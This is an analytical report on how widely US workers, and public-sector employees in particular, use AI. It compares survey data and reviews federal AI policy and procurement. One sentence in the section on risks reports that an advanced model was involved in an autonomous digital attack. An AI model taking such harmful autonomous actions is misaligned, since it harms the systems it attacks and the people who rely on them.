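| Q3 2024 | – | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | – | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | – | 32.7% |
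| Q2 2025 | 40% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | – |

From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, Gallup's figure rose by 12 percentage points, a relative increase of 30%, and the RPS figure rose by 10 points, or 29%. The gap between the two figures stayed between five and eight points throughout, as one would expect if both surveys tracked the same trend with different questions.

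In late 2025, when Gallup's total rose by only one point, the RPS rose by 3.4 points, its largest quarterly gain so far. This makes it more likely that the apparent plateau in Gallup's data was sampling error.

Hartley and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI use stopped rising in the second half of 2025 and dipped near the end of the year. They link this to falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini", but searches are weak evidence because people who use a chatbot every day don't need to search for its name. Use also rose again in early 2026 in both Gallup's survey and the RPS, so any pause was short.

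The two main series agree much less well before the spring of 2025. Gallup's total rose by 13 points between May 2024 and May 2025. The RPS began at 33.3% in August 2024, fell in November, and by the following May was less than two points above its starting level. If the RPS had always been about six points below Gallup, as it has been since, it would have been at about 21% in May 2024. It would then have had to rise 12 points in three months to reach its first reading, which is hard to believe.

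The two surveys differed in the same way on daily use. In the RPS, it was about 9% in November 2024. Gallup found 4% six months earlier and 8% six months later, so the close match at the end of 2025 is fairly recent.

Perhaps people who sign up for online surveys started using chatbots earlier than other workers. That would have inflated the RPS's 2024 figures, but by less in later years as other workers caught up. Gallup's respondents may also have become more likely to count what they do as AI use, or more willing to admit it. In either case, the RPS gives the least support to Gallup's finding for the year in which Gallup's figures rose fastest.

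Other evidence from that period clearly shows that AI use at work was increasing. Hartley and colleagues found a sharp rise in early 2025. Pew's strict measure rose by five percentage points in a year, or about 31%, and the RPS figure rose by the same proportion between November 2024 and November 2025. But the rise may have been steadier than Gallup's jump from 27% to 40% suggests.

CNBC's polls go back further. NYSSCPA's *Significant Number of Workers Using AI Worried* (2023) reported a December 2023 poll in which 29% of workers had used AI at work. By July 2026 the figure was 63%, a rise of 34 points in a little over two and a half years. Gallup's total use rose by 32 points in a little over three years. SurveyMonkey's levels may be too high, but its increase is close to Gallup's.

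### Half of workers, but about a fifth of firms

In the fourth quarter of 2025, 38% of Gallup's respondents said their organization had integrated AI tools. That share rose to 41%, 47% and 49% in the next three quarters. These numbers seem impossible to reconcile with the government's survey of businesses.

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms that had at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gave just over 21% for the second quarter.

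The Gallup and Census Bureau results differ mostly because Gallup counts workers and the Census Bureau counts firms. If a town has one firm with 40 employees that has introduced AI and four firms with ten employees each that have not, only 20% of its firms have introduced AI, but half of its workers work at one that has.

| | Employees | Has the firm introduced AI? | Employees who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
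| One large firm | 40 | Yes | 30 |
| Four small firms | 40 | No | 12 |
| Whole town | 80 | 1 firm in 5 | 42 |

A survey of firms in this town would find that 20% had introduced AI. A survey of workers would find that 50% had an employer with AI, because half of them work for the one large firm. 53% of workers would be using AI themselves, since some people at the large firm ignore the tools and some at the small firms use a chatbot without being asked to. All three percentages are correct, and they are close to the real ones for mid-2026.

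Jobs are more concentrated in large firms in the American economy than in the town. According to Allen, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms provide only 27% of jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total and provide 56% of jobs. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Poleg's (2026) chart of the Census data shows that in August about a fifth of the smallest firms used it, compared with more than a third of the largest.

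*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. When the researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees, the figure rose to 32%. Gallup's figure for employer integration was 38% at about the same time. Weighting by firm size therefore closes 14 points of the 20-point gap between the two surveys.

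The remaining six points have several possible causes. Gallup's respondents include government employees, while the Census survey covers only businesses. The Census question is limited to two weeks, while a worker can answer yes to Gallup about a tool the employer brought in a year ago. Whoever fills in the Census form for a large company may not know what every department does, and about one in ten firms said they did not know. But about one in five of Gallup's respondents did not know either, and some of them must work for employers that have AI, so the true gap could be wider than six points.

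Firms' answers also depend heavily on wording. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Allen reported that AI use by that measure grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from just under 6% to just under 10%. The new question covers any business function, and about 18% of firms reported using AI by the end of 2025. Among manufacturers the change of wording more than doubled the reported rate. For example, a factory that used AI only to write job advertisements had good reason to answer no until the question changed.

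Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found in November 2025 that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The economist John Haltiwanger, who helped design the Census Bureau's AI questions, discussed the discrepancy in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The Atlanta survey covered only about 1,000 firms. When Haltiwanger's team gave more weight to larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, the Census data produced rates of 50% to 70%. This suggests that the mix of firms explains much of the difference, though executives may also feel some pressure to say their company uses AI.

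On its tracking page, Gallup contrasts the 49% with the 32% of employees who use AI frequently and concludes that introducing AI does not guarantee its use. Gallup misstates the 49% there as a share of organizations, a rate that would be more than twice what the Census Bureau finds. The 49% is a share of employees, which makes it easier to compare with the 32%.

Employer integration rose by six points between February and May 2026, faster than the rise Kemp found in employees' own use. The overall rate in the Census survey changed by only about three points between December and May. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* noted that use rose among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Haltiwanger estimated that firms with fewer than 20 employees are 90% of all firms but provide only about 20% of jobs.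 Growth among the larger firms would therefore barely change the Census Bureau's overall rate, but it could change the answers of many workers in Gallup's survey.

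## Do government workers really use AI as much as private-sector workers?

Government workers are about as likely as private-sector workers to use AI at work, but they are less likely to use it often. Government also seems to have more desk jobs, where AI use is highest, so similar overall rates probably mean that a government employee uses AI somewhat less than a private-sector employee doing the same kind of work. Most of the evidence comes from Gallup's own panel.

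### Which differences are larger than chance

Makridis did not say how many people in each sector answered, so calculating a margin of error for either sector requires assumptions. The assumptions here are that 1,500 public and 5,000 private employees answered, and that weighting reduced precision in each group as much as in the whole sample.

Those numbers are probably conservative. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) uses 17 quarterly surveys of the same panel, with 80,084 responses from public employees and 175,694 from private ones, or about 4,700 and 10,300 per quarter. Gallup may ask only part of the sample about AI, but even half of 4,700 is well above 1,500.

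The table gives the margin of error on each difference for both sets of numbers.

| Difference | Size in points | Margin with 1,500 public and 5,000 private | Margin with 4,700 public and 10,300 private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use, public minus private | +2 | ±4.3 | ±2.6 |
| Frequent use, public minus private | −4 | ±3.6 | ±2.2 |
| Occasional use, public minus private | +6 | ±3.5 | ±2.1 |
| Public-sector total use, Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 | +15 | ±5.1 | ±2.9 |

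Government workers' two-point lead in total AI use could easily be due to chance, even with the larger samples. With the smaller samples, they could be anywhere from two points behind private-sector workers to six points ahead.

The four-point gap in frequent use is probably real. With the smaller samples, it only just exceeds the margin of error, and rounding adds some doubt because the unrounded figures behind 25% and 21% could be as little as three points apart. With the larger samples, the gap clearly exceeds the margin of error.

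The most certain difference between the sectors is that government has more occasional AI users, which is the only reason its total use matches the private sector's. About half of public-sector users use AI frequently, compared with 61% of private-sector users.

The rise in AI use among government workers since 2024 is far too large to be due to chance. Even allowing for the smaller samples, the true increase was probably between 10 and 20 percentage points.

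### Government had caught up by 2024

WCBM reported earlier private-sector figures, which it dated to early 2024 and early 2025. They presumably come from Gallup's second-quarter surveys.

| Survey | Public sector, total use | Private sector, total use | All employees, total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 17% | – | 21% |
| Q2 2024 | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Q2 2025 | – | 37% | 40% |
| Q4 2025 | 43% | 41% | 46% |

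In 2023, government workers were less likely to use AI than other workers. Government employs roughly 15% of American workers, so if 17% of government workers used AI and the national figure was 21%, the rate among everyone else must have been close to 22%. A year later, government workers were as likely to use AI as other workers, or slightly more likely. Since then, total use has risen by 15 percentage points in both sectors.

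Makridis wrote that government workers had been "closing what many had assumed was a wide technology gap" over the previous two years. They had closed the gap in total use by the spring of 2024, before most of the national rise in AI use.

Frequent use, however, rose less in the public sector than in the private sector. Smart Cities Dive reported a public-sector rise from 10% to 21%, while private-sector use went from around 11% in 2023, according to Makridis's working paper, to 25% at the end of 2025. The reported gap grew from about one point to four. Samples of this size can't show for certain that the actual gap widened, but there is no sign that it closed.

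### Why both sectors are below the national figure

The two sector rates, 43% and 41%, are both below the national rate of 46%. Nonprofit workers, whom the panel lists separately, would need an extraordinarily high rate of AI use to raise the overall average to 46%.

Take government as 15% of the workforce, nonprofits as 8% and private companies as the remaining 77%, which is roughly right for the United States. The nonprofit rate, x, then has to satisfy:

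0.15 × 43 + 0.77 × 41 + 0.08 × x = 46

Almost 100% of nonprofit employees would have to use AI for these figures to be consistent. Even with the most favorable rounding, which would make the true figures 43.5%, 41.5% and 45.5%, about 88% would have to use it. Only 77% of employees in the technology industry used AI at that time.

Gallup doesn't weight its sample by type of employer, so nonprofit and government workers may make up different shares of the sample than of the workforce. Even if nonprofits were 20% of the sample and government 25%, about 64% of nonprofit workers would have to use AI to raise the average enough, the same rate as in finance. But in Makridis's working paper, frequent use among nonprofit workers was about the same as in private companies in mid-2025 and slightly lower in early 2026. And if the release counted nonprofits as part of the private sector, there is no third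 group to raise the average.

More likely, the sector figures and the national figure come from different samples. In the working paper, which covers a narrower age range, total use for the fourth quarter of 2025 is 43.8%, about two points below Gallup's figure. If Makridis used the same sample for the release, nonprofits would need a rate of about 72%. That is still too high to believe, but using the narrower sample removes about half of the discrepancy. People who didn't name their type of employer might account for some of the rest.

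The timing also suggests a change in the sample. In the second quarter of 2024, the national figure was between the two sector figures, as expected. The private-sector figure was one point below the national figure then, three points below a year later, and five points below at the end of 2025.

Gallup's industry figures suggest that the public-sector figure is also too low. Slashdot's *AI Use at Work Has Increased, Gallup Poll Finds* (2026) lists total use at 42% in government and public policy, 56% in K-12 education (schools up to the end of high school) and 63% in colleges and universities. Nearly half of US public-sector jobs are in schools and universities. If 45% of public employees used AI at the K-12 rate and the rest at the government and public policy rate, total public-sector use would be about 48%, five points above the published figure. Some teachers may not have described themselves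 as government employees, which would lower the public-sector figure.

Makridis does not explain the mismatch in the text of the release. If both sector figures are too low by about the same amount, the comparison between them still holds, but nobody outside Gallup can check that. The result for frequent use is somewhat more reliable, because the private-sector figure of 25% was close to the national 26%. Private-sector occasional use was 16%, well below the national 20%, and government's small lead in total use depends on that low figure.

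### What the rates mean for similar jobs

Makridis acknowledged that a smaller share of private-sector jobs are white-collar. Private companies run nearly all of the country's shops, restaurants and factories, where people use AI least. A fair comparison would match government accountants and mechanics with their private-sector counterparts.

Gallup hasn't published such a comparison, but its figures for remote-capable jobs show how much the mix of jobs could matter. At the end of 2025, Kemp reported total AI use of 66% in these jobs and 32% in others, and frequent use of 40% and 17%. Suppose half of government jobs are remote-capable, compared with 40% of private ones, and people in each kind of job use AI at the national rate.

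| | Expected in government | Expected in the private sector | Expected difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 49.0% | 45.6% | +3.4 | +2 |
| Frequent use | 28.5% | 26.2% | +2.3 | −4 |

On these assumptions, government workers should be more than three points ahead of private-sector workers in total AI use and more than two points ahead in frequent use. Adjusted for the mix of jobs, they would be about one point behind in total use and six points behind in frequent use.

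The ten-point difference in remote-capable jobs is a guess. Fenizia and Makridis found that 47% of federal workers and 50% of state and local workers had a college degree, compared with 37% of private-sector workers, which is consistent with more office work in government. But many of those graduates are teachers, nurses or social workers, who can't do most of their work from home. If the true difference is smaller than ten points, the adjustment is smaller too, but the four-point gap in frequent use remains.

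Frequent AI use is 21% in the public sector, compared with 19% in retail and 40% in finance. Makridis describes government as in the middle of the range of industries, but its rate is only two points above retail's, which is low for a sector in which about half of employees have degrees.

### Federal workers compared with state and local workers

State and local employees, including teachers, police officers and city clerks, gave 78% of the public-sector responses in Fenizia and Makridis's data. A ten-point rise in AI use among federal workers would therefore raise the overall public-sector figure by only about two points.

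Makridis's working paper separates the groups and continues to the first quarter of 2026. It describes most of the results only approximately.

| Type of employer | Frequent use, 2023 | Frequent use, mid-2025 | Frequent use, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11% | About 21% | About 29% |
| Nonprofit | 7% | About 21% | Slightly below private |
| Federal government | 11% | Mid-teens | Mid-20s |
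| State or local government | 7% to 11% | Mid-teens | Mid-20s |

In 2023, federal workers were as likely as private-sector workers to use AI frequently, though less likely than any other group to use it occasionally. By mid-2025 they were about six percentage points behind on frequent use, and by early 2026 they had closed some of that gap.

The remaining gap of about four points between federal and private workers in early 2026 could be due to chance. Fenizia and Makridis's data include only about 1,030 federal employees per quarter. Assuming the same loss of precision from weighting, the margin of error on the gap is about 4.2 points, and it is wider if only some of those employees answered the AI questions. The federal rise of about ten points since mid-2025 is too large to be due to chance.

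From mid-2025 onward, the percentage of state and local workers who used AI occasionally was in the mid-to-high 20s, the highest of the four groups. In early 2026 about half of state and local workers used AI at least a few times a year, close to the 48.7% for all workers in the paper. They are therefore the main reason government's total use is so high. Makridis sees them as a large pool of people who have tried AI but not yet made it routine.

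The federal average also covers very different agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a handful of large agencies account for most federal AI use. The study drew on agencies' lists of AI projects, jobs data, official memos and interviews, so it is better evidence of what agencies do with AI than of how often their employees use it.

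Staff cuts probably explain little of the increase in AI use among federal employees. Federal employment began to fall in late spring 2025 because agencies hired fewer people, and resignations and retirements rose sharply from September. If many older employees who rarely used AI left, the federal rate would rise even if nobody who stayed changed their habits. But Fenizia and Makridis examined official personnel records and found no meaningful change in the make-up of the federal workforce.

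### The shutdown during the survey

Gallup ran its survey for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 30 October to 13 November, and 14 of those 15 days fell during the longest government shutdown in US history. The shutdown began on 1 October, after Congress failed to agree on funding. Zahn (2025), in *Government shutdown impact*, reported that it lasted 43 days and ended late on 12 November.

At least 670,000 federal employees were on furlough (unpaid leave), and about 730,000 more were working without pay, according to PBS's *The worst time to be a federal employee*. Gallup's question doesn't specify a time period, so a furloughed analyst could still describe normal working habits. But a person who had not worked for a month might well have answered "a few times a month" instead of "a few times a week". That would move some frequent users into the occasional group, consistent with the public sector's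 low frequent use and high occasional use.

But the effect can't have been large. The 670,000 furloughed workers were about 30% of federal civilian employees, and federal workers gave about 22% of the public-sector responses in Fenizia and Makridis's data, so about 7% of the public-sector sample was on furlough. If half of the frequent users in that group had given a lower answer, public-sector frequent use would have fallen by less than one point. The shutdown might explain a small part of the four-point gap with the private sector.

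The shutdown could have distorted the federal figure more, since furloughed workers were a much larger share of federal workers. If half of the furloughed federal workers who used AI frequently had answered "a few times a month", the federal figure for frequent use would have been about three points too low. The shutdown may also have affected who took part. Furloughed employees had more time for surveys, which could have raised their share of the sample, but some may have said they weren't working and dropped out, which would have lowered it.

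Some of the federal increase by Gallup's next survey, in February 2026, may have been a recovery from unusually low reported use in November. But frequent use also rose among state and local workers, whom the shutdown did not furlough, from the mid-teens to the mid-20s between mid-2025 and early 2026, so most of the federal rise was probably real.

### Other surveys of public employees

There is little independent evidence on how many US government employees use AI. The highest recent figure comes from *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology think tank. The research company Public First carried out the survey for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, and Google sponsored it. The survey covered 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Only 18% of them thought their governments used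 AI effectively.

The 70% figure isn't directly comparable to Gallup's 43% because it covers multiple countries. If each country had an equal sample, only about 330 respondents would be American, and a US-only figure would have a margin of error of around five points even before weighting.

A survey by Eagle Hill Consulting is closer in scope to Gallup's because it covered federal, state and local employees in the United States. FEDweek, a news service for federal staff, reported that 8% of them used generative AI daily at work and 61% never did. The other 39% used it at least sometimes, which falls between Gallup's public-sector figures of 28% for mid-2024 and 43% for late 2025. But the survey may predate 2025, so it can't confirm the latest figures. Among women, 66% never used generative AI. Women make up a larger share of the workforce in state and local government than in the private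 sector, which might also hold down government's overall rate of AI use.

ExecutiveGov's *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* reported a much higher number, but for a different question. Close to 90% of 250 federal technology leaders and influencers said they had adopted AI or intended to. That figure combines current use with plans, and the people who buy and run an agency's technology aren't representative of its whole staff. Google sells AI to governments, so it has an interest in high figures.

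A large official survey of federal workers would be the best check on Gallup's small federal sample. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, used to run one, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, has called on lawmakers to make the agency restore it. In 2025 the Partnership ran its own survey, which drew 11,083 respondents from 30 large and midsize agencies. That is more than ten times as many federal workers as Gallup reaches in a typical quarter, so adding Gallup's AI question to a survey of that size would give a far more precise federal figure.

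## What made AI use grow in government?

AI use probably grew in government, as it did elsewhere, because chatbots were cheap and easy enough for ordinary employees to start using on their own. Federal policy changed a lot in 2025, but most of the changes came too late and reached too few public employees to explain much of the rise to 43%. They may have had more effect since then.

Makridis attributes the growth partly to generative AI costing little and requiring little training, so employees can try it even where their employer has no formal AI program. Makridis also points to federal policy, arguing that many federal agencies treated AI mainly as a risk to manage until the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Managers who encourage their staff to use AI also get some of the credit from Makridis.

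### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event | Public-sector total use |
|---|---|---|
| 11–25 May 2023 | Gallup survey | 17% |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's order on AI | |
| 28 March 2024 | OMB's earlier guidance, M-24-10 | |
| 11–25 May 2024 | Gallup survey | 28% |
| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 | |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT for $1 per agency; launch of USAi | |
| 30 October–13 November 2025 | Gallup survey | 43% |
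| December 2025 | Launch of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform | |
| 29 December 2025 | Deadline for agencies' generative AI policies | |
| 1 October 2026 | Pay-per-use pricing for ChatGPT | |

GenAI.mil launched after 13 November 2025, too late to affect the survey that found 43%. The memo M-25-21 came out before that survey but after much of the rise. Public-sector use had already grown from 17% to 28% by May 2024, nearly a year before the memo.

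Gallup hasn't published a public-sector figure for May 2025. But national use rose by 19 points between May 2024 and November 2025, and 13 of those points came in the first year. If public-sector use followed the same path, it rose by about ten of its remaining 15 points by May 2025, when M-25-21 was only five weeks old. The other five or so points would include both the effect of anything the federal government did afterwards and any growth that would have happened anyway.

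The memo also applies only to federal agencies, whose staff make up about 22% of Gallup's public-sector respondents. If federal staff alone had caused the 15-point rise, the share of them who use AI would have had to increase by 68 points.

M-25-21 didn't apply to private companies, but their employees' total use also rose by 15 points between May 2024 and November 2025. If looser federal rules had been a major cause of the growth in government, use there should have risen faster than in private companies over that period, and it didn't. Government had already caught up by May 2024, under the older approach that the White House later called risk-averse.

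Cheap tools fit this pattern better because they reached every sector at about the same time. But price alone can't explain the growth, since ChatGPT had been free for about a year and a half before national use began to climb steeply. Better models, AI features in office software and familiarity with the tools probably helped too, although Gallup's data can't separate their effects.

### What M-25-21 changed

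OMB replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It now wanted agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation" and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risks of using AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recast each agency's Chief AI Officer as a "change agent" and advocate for AI.

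The rules themselves changed less:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Deadline for those safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
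| Large agencies' AI strategies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days |
| Generative AI | Assess useful applications and set safeguards | Write a policy on acceptable use within 270 days |

Both memos require agencies to have a Chief AI Officer, list their uses of AI every year, and test and assess any consequential system before relying on it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* similarly concluded that little had changed.

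The main relief gave agencies more time and more freedom to run pilots for high-stakes uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients, identifying suspects or deciding who gets benefits. This hardly matters for what Gallup measures, because asking a chatbot to shorten an email isn't a high-stakes use under either memo.

OMB used almost the same wording on generative AI both times, telling agencies to set safeguards that let staff use it "without posing undue risk". The second time, it added a deadline of 29 December 2025 for a written policy, more than six weeks after Gallup finished its interviews.

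President Biden's October 2023 order had already discouraged agencies from "broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI and told them to give staff secure access to it, at least for experiments and low-risk routine tasks (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then many agencies had started using generative AI. For a review of the technology, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it in 2023 or 2024, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs.

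Formal rules may matter less than how cautious officials feel, and the White House has a better case here. In a White House (2025) announcement of the memo, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for a "widening gap" in AI adoption. Gallup's data support the claim of a widening gap, since federal workers had fallen behind private-sector workers in frequent use by mid-2025. But state and local workers were about as far behind by then, and federal rules don't bind them.

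Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight federal agencies and found that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had often given them cover to innovate. This is decent evidence that a directive can change behavior, but the interviewees build AI projects, and ordinary employees may not need such cover to use a chatbot.

### How AI tools reached federal employees

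The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the federal government, made AI much cheaper for federal agencies in 2025. On 6 August, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1. It had previously cost $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. GSA struck similar deals for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

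Later that month GSA launched USAi, a free service that lets agencies try chatbots, code generators and document summaries from several companies. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. GSA also planned to start charging agencies to cover its costs in the 2027 fiscal year.

These offers probably contributed little to the 43%. Agencies had only eight weeks between the ChatGPT deal and the shutdown that overlapped with Gallup's survey. Security approval was also still a bottleneck. In *AI in Action* (2025), published on December 31, GSA expected to complete its first three approvals of AI services under a faster process in January 2026.

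Agencies' own chatbots are a more likely explanation, because some were available earlier. The State Department has StateChat, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built NIPRGPT. GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* reported that everyone in the Defense Department had access to NIPRGPT by default. But people with access may not have used it, and even wide use of these tools would have changed Gallup's public-sector figure only slightly.

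Cities and states have adopted AI for their own reasons. Smart Cities Dive reported that several cities use it to speed up building permits, and that San José's buses ran 20% faster after the city added AI to its traffic signals. Gallup's survey could well count a planner who checks applications with AI as a user, but it wouldn't count a bus driver just for getting more green lights. A city can therefore benefit a good deal from AI without adding many users.

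### GenAI.mil and the end of the $1 deals

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is the largest known AI rollout in the federal government. It launched in December 2025 with a military version of Gemini. Two months later, the department said the platform had passed one million unique users, MeriTalk reported. DefenseScoop (2026) put the number at 1.5 million in June, citing the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. By the end of August, when the department announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok, the platform had 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about three million, according to Fortune (2026).

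That is 57% of the workforce, but it isn't comparable to Gallup's 53% for all employees. A count of unique users normally includes people who logged in once and never returned, and many of these users are service members rather than civilian employees.

Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December, which would make the growth about twentyfold. The starting figure is less than 3% of the department's workforce, while roughly 15% of federal workers told Gallup in mid-2025 that they used AI frequently. Michael presumably counted only certain official tools, so some of the users added later had probably used AI at work before.

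GenAI.mil may have contributed to the rise in frequent AI use that Gallup found among federal workers in February 2026. But it was probably not the main cause, because frequent use rose by about as much among state and local workers, who had no access to the platform.

The available numbers for civilian agencies measure access. In September 2026, GSA said its AI deals had expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees. The federal government has only about 2.2 million civilian employees, so GSA must have included the military or counted some people more than once. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported OpenAI's own figure of over one million government employees with access to ChatGPT.

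The $1 price for ChatGPT ended on 30 September 2026. Under the new agreement, agencies pay for what they use at half the normal price, with no minimum, until the end of 2028. Some agencies may start to ration heavy use because each extra question now adds to the bill, which it didn't under the old deal. FedScoop noted that the Gemini and Claude deals were also due to expire on 30 September and that GSA had not yet announced plans to renew them.

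State, local and tribal governments can also buy ChatGPT under the new agreement. Most public employees work for them, so the agreement could eventually affect Gallup's public-sector figure more than any of the earlier federal deals. The newest figures by sector are from February 2026, which is too early to show any effect.

### Counting projects instead of people

Federal agencies also publish yearly lists of their AI uses. OMB's latest combined list, released in April 2026, has 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, including some still in planning and about 9% that agencies have retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that 1,818 were in operation or on trial. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425.

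Estimates of the total's growth differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105% increase from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings reported 69%. The lower rate matches the 2024 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). The 1,757 figure is probably an early count that left out late submissions, so 69% seems more reliable.

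Even the lower rate overstates the real growth, because agencies have become better at reporting. When GAO reviewed earlier lists from 23 civilian agencies, it told 15 agencies to add missing information and make their data follow the guidance. Brookings counted 710 uses in 2023, a fifth of the latest total, but that early count must have missed many. Some offices have instead overreported by listing ordinary statistical software as AI.

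The lists are also a poor measure of how many employees use AI. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form because listing every instance would be impractical. A chatbot that 50,000 people use every day could therefore take up less of a list than five experimental projects with a handful of users each. The lists leave out the Defense Department's GenAI.mil because the department doesn't contribute to them.

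The lists measure how many AI projects agencies take on. According to Brookings, the average large agency reported 211 uses in 2025, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones.

### Many users, few specialists

Like Makridis, Brookings found a shortage of AI specialists. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government has advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI. Makridis found that under 0.3% of public-sector job advertisements were AI-related, a lower share partly because it includes non-technical jobs such as teaching and policing.

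Federal advertisements for AI jobs rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, after Biden ordered a hiring drive. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' study in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. Many recent hires were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting staff. Brookings couldn't tell how many had left.

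AI hiring fell while AI use rose. This is good evidence that cheap tools drove the growth, because a caseworker can draft letters with a chatbot without an engineer's help.

Specialists matter more when an agency wants to build or check a larger system. The government relies heavily on contractors for this. Contractors were involved in about 63% of the projects for which agencies gave details, and in 72% of those in full operation. An agency without enough experts of its own may struggle to judge what it is buying. GAO has listed federal workforce management as a high-risk area since 2001.

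### The case for moving faster, and the risks

Supporters of faster adoption argue that it saves money and improves services. The White House's strongest example is the Department of Veterans Affairs, where doctors use AI to help find small growths in lung scans. The White House said this improves detection but gave no figures. GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings. That figure presumably compares discounted prices with normal ones, but agencies would surely have bought far fewer licenses at $191 per user.

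San José's faster buses are a more concrete benefit. But the buses and the lung scans both involve specialized systems, so neither is evidence that government gains much when more of its staff use chatbots.

Privacy is one of the main concerns. According to Brookings, GAO found that OMB's guidance for agencies doesn't fully address AI's privacy risks, including risks to sensitive data. GAO recommended that OMB identify the known risks that agencies should cover in their policies. These risks arise in everyday chatbot use as well as in large projects, since a caseworker can enter a citizen's medical details in either.

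Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies in August 2026. Weeks earlier, one of its advanced models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. The government version had passed a federal security review, but such reviews mainly examine how a cloud service protects data, not whether a model might take harmful actions. That risk will become more pressing as agencies move beyond chatbots. Kelley (2026), in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*, reported that the health department is planning a trial of more sophisticated tools.

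The evidence on accuracy is more indirect. Agencies must test high-impact systems, monitor them and give people a way to appeal, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the systems make many mistakes. The gaps don't prove that they do, because an agency may have tested a system without reporting the test. Brookings pointed to the Netherlands and Australia, where failures of government systems caused serious financial and psychological harm.

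Human review is the usual safeguard against AI errors, but staff cuts have made it harder. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a person checking AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 still requires agencies to provide suitable human oversight of high-impact AI. The Trump administration has promoted AI partly as a way to do more with fewer people, but the same cuts can remove the people who would catch AI's mistakes.

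Officials have continued to loosen the rules. Under M-25-21, agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in screening job applicants. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The distinction depends on how much weight a hiring manager gives the AI's assessment, which is hard for anyone else to know.

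The National Archives also told agencies that month that they need not keep records of AI use for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Employees therefore don't have to file every trivial exchange with a chatbot. But it will also be harder to find out later whether a chatbot contributed to a mistake, especially if staff interpret "personal convenience" broadly.

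## Who uses AI at work, and is the growth from new users or heavier use?

AI use is highest among people in technology, finance and other desk-based work, among leaders, and among workers from high-income households. These gaps have widened since 2023, and much of the difference seems to come from the kind of work people do. AI use is growing both because non-users are still starting and because many existing users are turning to it more often.

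### Industry and occupation

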